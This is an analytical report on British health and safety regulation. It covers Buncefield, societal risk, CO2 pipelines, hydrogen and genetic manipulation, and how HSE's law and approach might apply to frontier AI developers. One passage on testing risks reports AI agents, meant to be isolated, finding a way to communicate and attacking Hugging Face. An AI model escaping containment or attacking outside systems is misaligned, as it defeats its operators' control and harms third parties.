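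The 2011 deadline comes from a draft that the regulators still had to discuss with the industry, so it is good evidence of what they wanted but not of when depots complied. The exception for pressure surge shows that the regulators were applying the test of reasonable practicability, because they did not insist on an additional barrier where it might make an accident more likely.

By then, the additional measures were already becoming the minimum standard. In April 2008, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) published *Containment of Bulk Hazardous Liquids at COMAH Establishments*, guidance on bunds and site drainage to support the containment policy. It calls the policy's measures "the good practice which constitute the minimum level of compliance" with COMAH. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and Environmental Standards for Fuel Storage Sites* (2009) set minimum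 standards of control for every site that stores large volumes of petrol, and included guidance on automatic overfill protection. The group succeeded the original task group of regulators and industry, so an operator could not easily dismiss its standards as one inspector's preference.

An operator had a much weaker case against installing an automatic system after 2009 than in 2005. HSE does not let operators use cost-benefit analysis to argue for less than good practice, so the main remaining questions were when an existing site had to upgrade and whether it could control the risk equally well in another way. edie's *Buncefield blast leads to tighter fuel storage regs* reported that depots failing to meet the containment standards would face enforcement action. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), which covers environmental risks, still uses overfill protection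 as an example, comparing a system that a single fault could disable with one that has independent parts.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's new standards initially gave priority to petrol. The group also considered other substances that could form a large flammable cloud, but had not yet decided how far its guidance should apply to them. The operator of a tank of some other volatile liquid therefore could not look up what was required, and still had to ask what more it could do.

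Buncefield is strong evidence that British regulators will require more than existing industry practice once an accident has exposed its weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that they do so beforehand. The principle of independent safeguards was not new in 2005, and some depots already had automatic systems. Others still relied on manual ones, although the regime had been in force for several years and its central questions were what more the operator could do and why it had not done it.

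### Risks that inspectors did not enforce against

Under the policy reported in circular 37, HSE asked major-hazard operators to reduce purely societal risks voluntarily, but did not enforce those reductions.

A hypothetical chlorine store shows how much risk this policy could leave in place. Suppose 6,000 people live around the store, and each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a large release, which would drift over about 100 of them and kill them all. The wind is equally likely to blow in any direction. Each resident's risk of death is then about 1 in 1.2 million a year, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But under the criteria in circular 37, an accident that kills 100 people is broadly acceptable only if its chance is below 1 in 1 million a year, and unacceptable if its chance is above 1 in 10,000. The chance of a large release at the store is 50 times the first limit and half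 the second.

Over 25 years, removing the risk would prevent 0.125 expected deaths, worth about £206,000 at the value HSE used in the circular. A £500,000 measure that did this would have a proportion factor of about 2.4. That would be hard to call grossly disproportionate for a risk so near the unacceptable limit, where HSE's working factor was about 10. By HSE's account, good practice alone would not be enough at this site, but its policy was not to force an operator that refused the measure to adopt it.

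HSE also moved away from giving large accidents extra weight when judging whether an operator had done enough. Its assessors had a quick method of estimating a site's societal risk, which produced one figure that gave extra weight to accidents with many victims and another that was the expected number of deaths. After research questioned the extra weighting, HSE told assessors to use expected deaths for these judgments. On that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of killing one.

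HSE does not explain in the circular why it chose not to enforce. It may have doubted that it would win in court, given the lack of case law on societal concerns. The notice withdrawing the circular does not say whether the policy continues.

The policy made less difference where good practice already required the measure. An inspector at a petrol depot, for example, would not have to prove that the societal risk justified an automatic overfill system, because regulators had written the system into a standard for the whole sector. That standard gave inspectors a firmer basis for demanding it than a societal risk calculation could. Enforcement remained hardest at unusual sites with no such standard and many neighbours, each at low individual risk.

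### What reaches the public record

An inspector who cannot reach agreement with an operator can serve a notice under the 1974 Act. An improvement notice requires the operator to remedy a breach of the law by a certain date, and a prohibition notice stops an activity that could cause serious injury. The operator can appeal against either to an employment tribunal. COMAH adds a power to prohibit the operation of a site whose measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are seriously deficient. HSE's current guides include a procedure, developed by the Competent Authority and the industry, for operators who want to challenge a regulatory decision.

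Neither the steelworks nor the reactor case, as published, involved a notice. This is to be expected, because HSE's instructions told inspectors to discuss a further measure and agree on it with the operator. An inspector has no reason to serve a notice if the operator agrees to install a gas detector, for example, or persuades the inspector that it is unnecessary. A count of notices would therefore miss both the requests that operators accepted and those that inspectors dropped.

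Even a notice that requires a particular measure may not show whether the inspector went beyond good practice. A reader would have to compare the measure with the standards that applied to the site at the time. A notice requiring an automatic overfill system could have gone beyond common practice in 2005, but by 2010 it would only have enforced the published minimum.

Safety reports contain more detail, because the operator has to describe its measures and justify not doing more. A comparison of two successive reports from the same site might show that the operator had added a detector. But the operator could have added it at an inspector's request, after its own review or because a new code required it, and it need not give the reason in either report.

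## How HSE has treated new technologies that lacked good practice

When a new technology has no settled standard, HSE has to decide what to ask for instead. It has had to do this for carbon dioxide transport and storage, for hydrogen in the gas network and, in the 1970s, for genetic manipulation.

### Carbon dioxide in very large quantities

Carbon capture and storage means collecting carbon dioxide (CO2) from power stations and factories, moving it by pipeline or ship, and injecting it into rock deep underground. Industry has long experience of CO2, but mostly in much smaller quantities. In *Assessment of the major hazard potential of carbon dioxide (CO2)* (2011), Harper, then a specialist inspector at HSE, wrote that an industrial site might store about 1,000 tonnes, while a large coal-fired power station could produce up to 30,000 tonnes a day. Harper expected a single pipeline to hold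 as much as 10,000 tonnes, although valves could divide it into sections after a leak.

CO2 can suffocate people by displacing oxygen at a concentration of about 50 per cent in air, but it is also toxic and threatens life immediately at 15 per cent. The margin between a harmful dose and a deadly one is small. Harper estimates that breathing 7.9 per cent CO2 for ten minutes would kill between 1 and 5 per cent of people, and that 10.5 per cent would kill half. In 2008, a fire-extinguishing system in Mönchengladbach, Germany, accidentally released about 15 tonnes of CO2, which spread outside the building in still air. The gas poisoned 107 people, 19 of whom went to hospital, but nobody died.

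Nobody could say with confidence how far a much larger cloud would spread. Pipeline operators compress CO2 into a liquid-like state called dense phase. If the pressure suddenly drops, the CO2 expands and cools sharply, and some of it may turn into dry ice. Harper found few computer models for such releases and believed that nobody had validated any of them. HSE's own software at first gave no meaningful results. The developers of PHAST, a commercial program, had improved it using experimental data, but the data were confidential, so HSE could not check the program's accuracy.

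The choice of model could determine whether a housing estate fell inside the danger zone. For one release of 1,000 tonnes from a refrigerated tank, PHAST gave a hazard distance of 85 metres, within which people outdoors would receive a dose that kills at least 1 to 5 per cent of them. When HSE fed PHAST's output into its own preferred model of how gas spreads, the distance rose to 263 metres, which covers nearly ten times the area.

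Harper concluded that the hazard distance for a sudden release from storage could be anywhere from 50 to 400 metres. Although the range was wide, it was enough to show that CO2 could cause a major accident, comparable to those from substances already under permissioning regimes. HSE reached this view before any CO2 pipeline had poisoned people in a town. When one ruptured in the United States in 2020, 200 people had to leave their homes and 45 went to hospital, according to HSE's *Options assessment* (2024).

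### What HSE asked for before the law changed

The general duties in the 1974 Act applied to CO2 from the start, but it was unclear whether the more specific rules for major hazards did. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 impose extra duties on pipelines that carry a "dangerous fluid", and CO2 did not clearly count as one. If it did not, the operator of a CO2 pipeline would not have to notify HSE before building it, the local authority would not have to prepare an emergency plan, and planners could approve houses beside the pipeline without considering the danger.

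The offshore rules had similar gaps. In 2013 ministers had extended some of them to the storage of "gas", but the planned projects would handle CO2 in its liquid-like state. Some would inject it from a ship straight into the seabed, without the fixed installation that the safety case rules were written for.

HSE gave operators interim advice in its *Guidance on conveying carbon dioxide in pipelines*. Until detailed standards were available, operators were to use "sound engineering and empirical evidence" to support any modelling that had not been fully validated. HSE also told them to control the amount of water in the CO2, because the two form an acid that corrodes steel, and to choose pipe tough enough to stop a crack from running along it. An operator that wanted to reuse an old gas pipeline had to reassess the original design.

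HSE used natural gas as a benchmark for the overall level of protection. Its research had found that a ruptured dense-phase CO2 pipeline posed a similar level of risk to a ruptured high-pressure natural gas pipeline, so it advised designers to consider putting CO2 in a similar hazard category. Some good practice existed. The classification company DNV had published a recommended practice for CO2 pipelines in 2010, and the Energy Institute, a professional body, had issued guidance on plant design and hazard analysis. But none of the general pipeline codes covered dense-phase CO2.

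HSE therefore asked mainly for more evidence and for safeguards borrowed from a similar hazard. It did not tell operators to wait until the science was complete.

### New rules in 2026

In October 2024 HSE proposed to close the legal gaps, and it consulted on its proposals in the summer of 2025. HSE (2026) reports that 40 of the 77 responses supported classifying CO2 as a dangerous fluid. Many respondents wanted the rules to be proportionate to the risk. Nine objected to basing a requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipe diameter, and wanted it based on risk instead. HSE decided to go ahead, and raised two of its cost estimates by 25 per cent after respondents called them too low.

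The rules took effect on 6 April 2026, according to HSE's *Public consultation response*. CO2 in carbon capture pipelines is now classed as a dangerous fluid, and the offshore safety case regime covers its storage.

Critics of the rules could use HSE's own figures against them. HSE estimated that compliance would cost about £1.6 million a year for each offshore installation and £83,000 for each onshore pipeline, and that a major accident could cost about £1 billion. On those figures, the offshore rules break even only if they reduce an installation's annual chance of such an accident by about 1 in 625, which is a large reduction to expect at a single installation. For an onshore pipeline, a reduction of about 1 in 12,000 would be enough. HSE admitted that it did not know how much the rules would reduce the risk, but it rejected alternatives to regulation because an accident could be so severe.

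But there is little sign that HSE's caution slowed the industry. The new rules came fifteen years after Harper's paper, and no carbon capture pipeline was yet operating in Britain when HSE reported on its consultation. Respondents disputed details and costs, but HSE says it received no significant objection to the pipeline proposals.

COMAH still does not list CO2 as a dangerous substance. A capture site falls under COMAH only if it holds enough of some other dangerous substance, as HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* (2026) explains. HSE had given priority to pipelines and offshore storage because the industry did not plan to store much CO2 onshore. If the industry starts storing much more there, the omission will matter, because Harper's longest hazard distances came from large tanks of cold liquid CO2. For now, the operator of such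 a tank is bound only by the general duties and other general safety law.

### Release experiments and the first injection test

HSE did some of the research itself. Scientists at its Buxton laboratory carried out experiments with CO2, some at field scale, and helped to write good-practice guidelines. *Evaluation of multi-phase atmospheric dispersion models* (Gant, Narasimhamurthy and colleagues, 2014) compared the predictions of three models with measurements from field-scale releases. HSE had been unable to make this kind of check on PHAST in 2011.

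A later project, Skylark, studies the harder case of a buried pipeline that bursts and leaves a crater. HSE (2023) described plans in which DNV would rupture pipes six or eight inches wide and release CO2 over simple and complex terrain, and HSE would test the models against the results. Terrain matters because the cold cloud is heavier than air and can collect in low places. In 2025, DNV still described the large-scale experiments as future work.

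The law is therefore in place before the standard is finished. Another programme of full-scale pipeline tests was due to start in mid-2026 and last about two years, and DNV's *Joint industry project* says the results will help update DNV's recommended practice. In the meantime, operators have to fill the gaps themselves. HSE's *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage* tells them to continue work on release modelling, separation distances and design, and warns that existing standards, such as those for natural gas, "may not always be sufficient". This is firmer than the earlier advice, which relied heavily on the comparison with natural gas.

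Britain's first test injection of CO2 took place before the new rules. In February 2025, the energy company Perenco began injecting it into a depleted part of the Leman gas field, under the southern North Sea. The company shipped in 5,000 tonnes in 11 loads, according to gasworld's *Perenco completes UK's first CO2 injection test for CCS*. Perenco had completed 15 injection cycles by April, and the trade magazine Offshore (2025) reports that the rig was said to be the first in the country with an approved safety case for this work. Perenco reported no operational problems.

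HSE says it advised the operator on what the law required and inspected the work onshore and offshore during the test. It describes this as helping the company find its own solutions, which fits the goal-setting approach of the 1974 Act. The test was also small, since the power station in Harper's example would produce 5,000 tonnes in about four hours.

The test gave Perenco information about how a depleted reservoir responds to CO2. The separate release experiments matter because the test could not show what would happen if a full-sized pipeline burst near a town. There is also little experience of complete systems. The North Sea Transition Authority, which licenses offshore storage, published two pipeline studies in July 2026. One found no significant obstacle in the hardware, but NSTA (2026) notes that few large offshore CO2 pipelines have operated anywhere in the world.

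### Hydrogen in the gas network

Hydrogen is also a familiar industrial chemical, and onshore sites that hold large quantities already fall under COMAH, but sending it into homes through the existing gas network was new. Hydrogen ignites more easily than natural gas and burns at a wider range of concentrations in air, roughly 4 to 75 per cent compared with 5 to 15 per cent. Its small molecules also leak more easily.

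Hydrogen raised the opposite legal problem to CO2, because the Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 limit hydrogen in the gas network to 0.1 per cent. A company that wanted to add more needed permission from HSE, which can exempt companies from some requirements if health and safety will not suffer.

HSE had already used this power in Oban, where a 12-month exemption allowed the network company SGN to supply natural gas with a Wobbe index outside the legal range, according to HSE's *Innovation in regulation* (2017). The Wobbe index measures how much heat a gas delivers through a given burner, and the wrong value can cause an appliance to produce more carbon monoxide. The trial was meant to test whether this happened in people's homes. HSE was also working on similar requests for Campbeltown, Thurso and Wick, and planned to add the results to the evidence for changing the national limits.

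Industry complained that those limits were costly because importers had to adjust foreign gas before it could enter the network. It expected large savings if the trial succeeded. HSE responded by letting SGN collect evidence in one small network before anyone changed the rule for the whole country.

The first hydrogen trials followed the same pattern. HyDeploy, an industry project, wanted to supply a blend of natural gas and up to 20 per cent hydrogen by volume. Before HSE granted an exemption in 2018, the project had to provide evidence that the blend would be as safe as natural gas, including tests on appliances and materials. It then supplied about 100 homes and 30 university buildings on Keele University's private network. A second trial supplied about 670 homes on the public network at Winlaton, near Gateshead, from 2021.

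HSE needed the laboratory evidence because a small trial reveals very little about rare accidents. If gas explosions affected one home in a million each year and hydrogen quadrupled the rate, the chance of even one explosion in a year-long trial with 670 homes would be less than 1 in 300. The trial could identify faulty appliances or frequent leaks, but it couldn't show whether explosions had become more common.

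In separate tests of pure hydrogen, HSE's scientists at Buxton took used pipes and fittings from the gas network and tested them with both hydrogen and natural gas. Those that did not leak natural gas did not leak hydrogen either, and those that leaked released between 1.1 and 2.2 times as much hydrogen as natural gas by volume. For the government's Hy4Heat programme, the engineering firm Arup estimated in 2021 that, without further precautions, pure hydrogen would cause about four times as many explosions in homes as natural gas. Fitting each home with two valves that shut off an unusually fast flow would bring the number of injuries back to about the present level.

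In that estimate, the comparison with natural gas led directly to an additional safeguard. But being as safe as natural gas is a different test from the general duty. A hydrogen supplier that meets this standard may satisfy the condition for an exemption and still have to take any further measure that is reasonably practicable.

In 2023, ministers abandoned two proposed village trials of pure hydrogen. They said the one at Whitby, in Ellesmere Port, lacked local support and the one at Redcar would not have enough hydrogen, and they did not give caution about explosions as the reason for either decision.

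HSE handled offshore hydrogen production more like the way it handled CO2. Under the old rules, a platform that made hydrogen from seawater would have counted as a non-production installation, because it extracted no oil or gas. HSE thought this classification gave it too little opportunity to check the design, and the 2026 regulations extend the offshore regime to these platforms.

### Genetic manipulation in the 1970s

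In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The technique was not known to have made anyone ill, but nobody could estimate the chance that it would. In 1974 a group of leading American scientists called for a voluntary pause in the experiments that worried them most.

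In 1976, a British government working party under Sir Robert Williams proposed four levels of containment. They ranged from little more than a well-run microbiology laboratory to conditions similar to those in laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. The government also set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which advised scientists on the level each experiment needed.

The Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations 1978 then required anyone planning such work to notify both HSE and the advisory group, but added little else to the existing law. The group advised on containment, and if a laboratory ignored that advice, HSE's inspectors could rely on the general duties of the 1974 Act. Notification gave HSE a list of who was doing what, which it could not have compiled from accidents alone.

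The first containment levels depended partly on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans, as a cautious guess about danger. At the end of the decade, the advisory group adopted a scheme from the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, based instead on three questions about how harm might occur: whether the organism could get into a person's body and survive there, whether the inserted gene would be active, and whether its product would do any damage.

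Scientists gave each answer a rough probability and multiplied them. If each probability were 1 in 1,000, the combined figure would be one in a billion. A researcher could reduce the first probability by using a weakened strain that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and so might be allowed a lower level of physical containment. The method is sound only if the three probabilities are independent, which some operators of fuel depots later overlooked.

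Experiments also made some of the early fears less plausible. British researchers had volunteers swallow the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it did not establish itself in the gut. As such evidence accumulated and years passed without an outbreak, the advisory group moved many experiments to lower levels of containment.

HSE continued in this direction with the 2014 version of the rules, which it describes as more risk-based and flexible than the previous version while keeping the essential protections. One of its reasons for the change was to avoid putting British firms at a competitive disadvantage, so it evidently accepted that unnecessary caution has drawbacks.

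### Evidence, safeguards and small beginnings

The three cases differ in what HSE asked for first and in how much new law it needed:

| | Carbon dioxide | Hydrogen in the gas network | Genetic manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unknown | How far a large cloud would spread | Whether old pipes and appliances would be as safe as with natural gas | Whether an altered organism could infect and harm people |
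| First demand | Evidence to support the models, and design similar to natural gas pipelines | Evidence of equal safety before each trial | Notification, with containment set by an advisory group |
| Small-scale stage | One injection test | A private network, then part of a public one | Strict containment first, with later relaxation |
| Change in the law | New rules in 2026, before large-scale use | Exemptions for individual trials | New rules in 1978, early in the technology's use |

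The authorities' most consistent demand was for extra evidence. Genetic manipulation was the only case in which they began with safeguards that they later judged excessive for many experiments. Containment suited this approach because a laboratory could easily move its work to a simpler room once the danger proved smaller. A pipeline's route and wall thickness are expensive to change once it is buried, so there is more reason to do the research first.

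A small trial helps only if it reveals something about the dangers of the full-scale version. The homes at Winlaton had the same kinds of boilers and cookers as homes elsewhere, so problems with ordinary use would probably have shown up. The injection test involved far too little CO2 to reveal anything about a major release.

HSE relied on existing duties where it could, but these did not guarantee it advance notice of CO2 pipelines or genetic experiments. It needed new regulations in both cases to guarantee that notice.

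These cases do not establish a general policy. All three involved a danger that specialists had recognised early, and both energy projects had government support, so companies had good reason to cooperate. HSE has reacted more lightly to other new technology. In 2017 it described the effects of bringing factory robots into farming as uncertain, and it planned research to improve its advice. Many other new machines have probably reached British workplaces without HSE publishing anything about them, so a selection of well-documented cases will miss them.

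## Whether British health and safety law covers frontier AI

HSE could rely on the general duties for CO2 pipelines and genetic laboratories because the 1974 Act covers employers in every industry. Whether it could do the same with a frontier AI developer depends mainly on section 3, the company's duty to people it does not employ. No court appears to have applied section 3 to an AI developer, so the answer has to be argued from the section's wording and from cases about other industries.

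### Section 3 applied to a developer

HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* sets three conditions for section 3 to apply. There must be a duty holder, someone it does not employ must face a risk to their health or safety, and that risk must arise from the conduct of the duty holder's undertaking. A hypothetical company in London trains a model, tests whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and sells access to it online. The company has employees, so it meets the first condition.

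HSE says "undertaking" means enterprise or business. This company's business is training, testing and selling models, so the ordinary meaning covers all three. HSE adds that whether an activity is part of the undertaking depends on the facts of each case, and cites *R v Associated Octel* (1996). In that case, the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a fire at its plant burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank. By analogy, an AI developer that hired an outside firm to test its model could still be responsible for the test, especially if it controlled how and where the firm worked.

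Section 3 covers only risks to health or safety, which excludes much of what people fear from AI. It does not cover a model that leaks personal data or discriminates against job applicants, but it could cover one that helps someone make a nerve agent. Whether it covers mental illness is less clear. HSE counts stress, depression and anxiety as work-related ill health, so a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot which caused these conditions in its users put their health at risk.

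Testing can also create risks for outsiders. In September 2026, the AI minister told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI) had all reported such incidents. In the best-known incident, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

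That attack breached a company's computers and does not seem to have endangered anyone's health, so it would probably fall outside section 3. Section 3 could apply if the agents might just as easily have broken into a hospital's systems, because the prosecution has to prove only a possibility of danger. The developer could reply that the danger was fanciful or that nobody could have foreseen it, but this is harder to argue after the incidents of 2026.

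### When a customer causes the harm

Suppose a customer uses the London company's model to plan a poison gas attack. None of the judgments described so far settles whether the company has breached section 3. The case for a breach is that the section concerns exposing people to risk, and the company did this by selling a model that could help plan such an attack. *Associated Octel* offers limited support, since the chemical company was held responsible for a fire that started during a contractor's work. But the contractor was on the company's site at its request, which is not true of a criminal customer. HSE also does not expect duty holders to deal with risks outside their control.

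The answer may therefore depend on how the company supplies the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can refuse requests, look for suspicious accounts and close them. A court could then ask whether it was reasonably practicable to do more. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone can copy to run the model, it gives up most of that control. A prosecutor would have to argue that publication was itself part of the undertaking and exposed the public to the risk. The wording of the law plausibly supports that argument, but no court appears to have tested it.

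Section 6 of the Act also places duties on manufacturers and suppliers of articles and substances for use at work. Such articles include a factory robot with a model inside it, but probably not a general-purpose model that customers use over the internet.

### Companies and computers abroad

The Act applies in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has separate but similar legislation, as DavidsonMorris' *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974* explains. The government can extend the Act beyond Great Britain by Order in Council, as it has for offshore oil and gas installations, but it does not appear to have done so for AI.

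This limit matters because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes these firms as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. Google DeepMind, based in London, is an exception. Several American developers also have offices there, which an inspector could visit. But a British subsidiary is responsible only for its own undertaking. If its parent in California trains and releases a model, a prosecutor would have to show that the British company did something that created the risk.

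The location of the computers probably matters less. A company whose staff in London direct a training run on rented computers in Norway is arguably still conducting its undertaking in London. If a company has no staff in Britain, the only argument open to a prosecutor is that selling access to British customers amounts to conducting an undertaking here. No direct authority seems to support that argument, and a British court would struggle to enforce a fine against such a company.

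### What HSE says about AI

HSE does not claim to regulate frontier developers. Its statement on AI says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it covers, AI in machinery and other products for use at work, and AI that affects its role in protecting "people and places". The last category could include a developer whose model endangers the public, but HSE gives no such example. HSE says the Act's goal-setting duties apply whatever technology a business uses. Businesses must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, from any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable.

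HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a January 2026 outline of HSE's approach and interprets it as treating AI like any other risk at work. HSE's research also focuses on AI in the workplace. One report drew on about 250 cases of AI in the industries HSE regulates, including inspecting equipment, controlling machinery and monitoring workers, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. AISI has supported HSE research on major hazards, but that research is about using AI in process safety.

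According to the draft minutes of HSE's board meeting on 27 January 2026 (HSE, 2026), inspectors were alert to duty holders' use of AI, but the law required duty holders to identify and manage the risks in their own workplaces. If a refinery uses a model to control a valve, HSE will therefore expect the refinery to show that this is safe.

HSE planned to publish new guidance on AI during 2026/27, but does not appear to have done so by December 2026. It also does not appear to have served a notice or brought a prosecution over an AI model. Ministers do not emphasise health and safety law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) responded to a question asked in January about safeguards for AI by giving data protection, competition, equality and online safety as examples of existing rules that apply.

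Even if section 3 covers the London company, the borough council might enforce it instead of HSE. According to HSE's account of how it regulates, local authorities generally inspect offices. HSE's board heard at the January meeting that councils were struggling to recruit and keep competent staff for this work. HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* says authorities should consider who has the powers and expertise to lead an investigation. AISI has the most relevant expertise but is not a regulator.

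### A duty without a permit

Section 3 would also constrain a developer much less than a permissioning regime would, because a general duty does not require a company to tell anyone what it is doing. No British law appears to require a frontier developer to submit a safety case to HSE or any other regulator.

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities related to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They include the regulators for communications, data protection and equality, none of which can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* states that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block unacceptably risky releases.

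If section 3 covers a developer, an inspector could enter its premises, demand documents and serve a prohibition notice on an experiment or release that risked serious personal injury. No inspector appears to have tried this. An inspector would also first have to find out what the developer was planning, because AI developers do not have to notify HSE of their experiments. Genetic laboratories have had to do so since 1978.

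AISI tests models before their release, but only with the developers' cooperation, and foreign governments can block its access. The Trump administration stopped testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October 2026 Narayan announced AISI had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. HSE does not need this kind of permission to inspect a British refinery.

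Ministers could try to require notification through new regulations under the 1974 Act. But HSE says it would propose new requirements only if guidance, a voluntary industry code or a British Standard could not adequately protect people. The main proposals for AI would instead create a new law and a new regulator.

### Proposals for an AI law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that high-risk systems could need approval before release or deployment, which would be a form of permissioning. The committee also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, with the details left to public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes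 Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But the committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so its idea of high risk may not match HSE's idea of a major hazard.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published in November, comes closer to HSE's approach. It suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and identifies a lack of controls on training and on models that a company uses internally before release. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

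The government has promised less. In October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She warned that the reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack, and not to AI companies.

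| Proposal | What it could require of developers | Who would enforce it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Due diligence, and approval for high-risk systems | A new independent AI body | No government reply apparently published |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | A duty to prevent harm, independent checks, and a halt to training or deployment if ordered | A new regulator, separate from AISI | Recommended for the next parliamentary session |
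| Government amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, October 2026 | Possibly incident reporting | Not settled | Bill in the House of Lords in October |

The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Members of Parliament have proposed laws without government backing, including an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes this bill as the latest in a series. In the Lords, one member proposed amending the cyber bill to give AISI statutory powers, and another proposed a single cyber regulator, which the government has so far rejected. None of these proposals appears to give HSE the leading role.

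### HSE's approach without HSE's powers

Even if the Act does not cover frontier AI, the reasoning behind it might still be useful. HSE holds that those who create a risk are best placed to control it, and an AI developer usually knows more about its model than any official does. A goal-setting duty would also suit a fast-changing technology. Without any new law, a company's board or AISI could ask what more the company could do and why it has not done it.

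Digital regulation has borrowed from health and safety law before. Carnegie UK (2022) says it created the approach behind the Online Safety Bill, a statutory duty of care that focuses on systems and processes. The duty's designers modelled it partly on the 1974 Act, but their version also included a regulator to enforce it.

The case against relying on analogy is that HSE's expectations depend on its powers. An operator that rejects a safeguard may have to justify the decision in court, where section 40 puts the burden of proof on the operator. A developer outside the Act has no such burden, so people who want a safeguard have to persuade the developer, which can treat uncertainty about how likely a disaster is as a reason to wait.

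Recent parliamentary evidence supports this objection. Society for Computers & Law reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. Before Buncefield, even regulators with powers to act had not made every petrol depot install automatic overfill protection.

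The analogy is therefore more useful for deciding what people should ask of developers than for predicting what developers will do. It has some indirect force where HSE already supervises a developer's customer. A refinery that wants to use a frontier model must justify doing so, and can refuse to buy the model unless the developer supplies evidence that it is safe for the task. That evidence would cover the risks at the refinery, but probably not the risk that another customer uses the same model to plan an attack.

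## Whether frontier AI meets HSE's conditions for going beyond good practice

A company's board or a government institute can apply HSE's five conditions to frontier AI even if the 1974 Act does not cover the developer. HSE does not appear to have done this, so doing it means arguing by analogy from guidance for chemical works, offshore platforms and similar sites. The analogy fits some conditions better than others, and it fits accidents in a developer's own laboratory better than harm its customers cause.

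### What developers already treat as standard

Many frontier developers have published similar safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists what the policies share. Developers set conditions for halting development, state when they will test a model for dangerous capabilities, and aim to bring out its full abilities in those tests. They also provide for internal and external oversight. METR notes that each policy is nevertheless unique.

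The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, prohibits releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Laws and general standards add to these policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models subject to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act, and draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

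HSE would probably not accept any of this as relevant good practice yet. An industry cannot create good practice by itself, and HSE does not appear to have recognised a code for frontier AI. A phrase like "sufficiently minimized" also leaves the developer to decide how much risk may remain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that established risk management has explicit methods for deciding this, including ALARP, whereas frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds that trigger particular safeguards.

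Many developers also assess marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk compared with a baseline. Developers choose different baselines, and these change over time. If ten successive models each add 10 per cent to the risk from those already available, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the total risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that overall risk could grow this way undetected. HSE's tolerability limits avoid this problem because they are fixed amounts of risk.

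OpenAI's governance framework has a narrower gap. The company applies its processes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, so a prototype that is never released may not be covered.

But established good practice covers some of a developer's work well. Security engineers have long known how to run software they do not trust, by giving each program only the access it needs, separating systems from one another and checking identities. For this work, an inspector would first ask whether the developer had met good practice, and could judge that without a theory of frontier AI.

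### Many deaths from one event

California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. HSE's limit for major industrial sites is also set for an accident with 50 deaths. The legislators evidently thought that a frontier model could contribute to an accident on that scale, but their definition is not evidence that it will.

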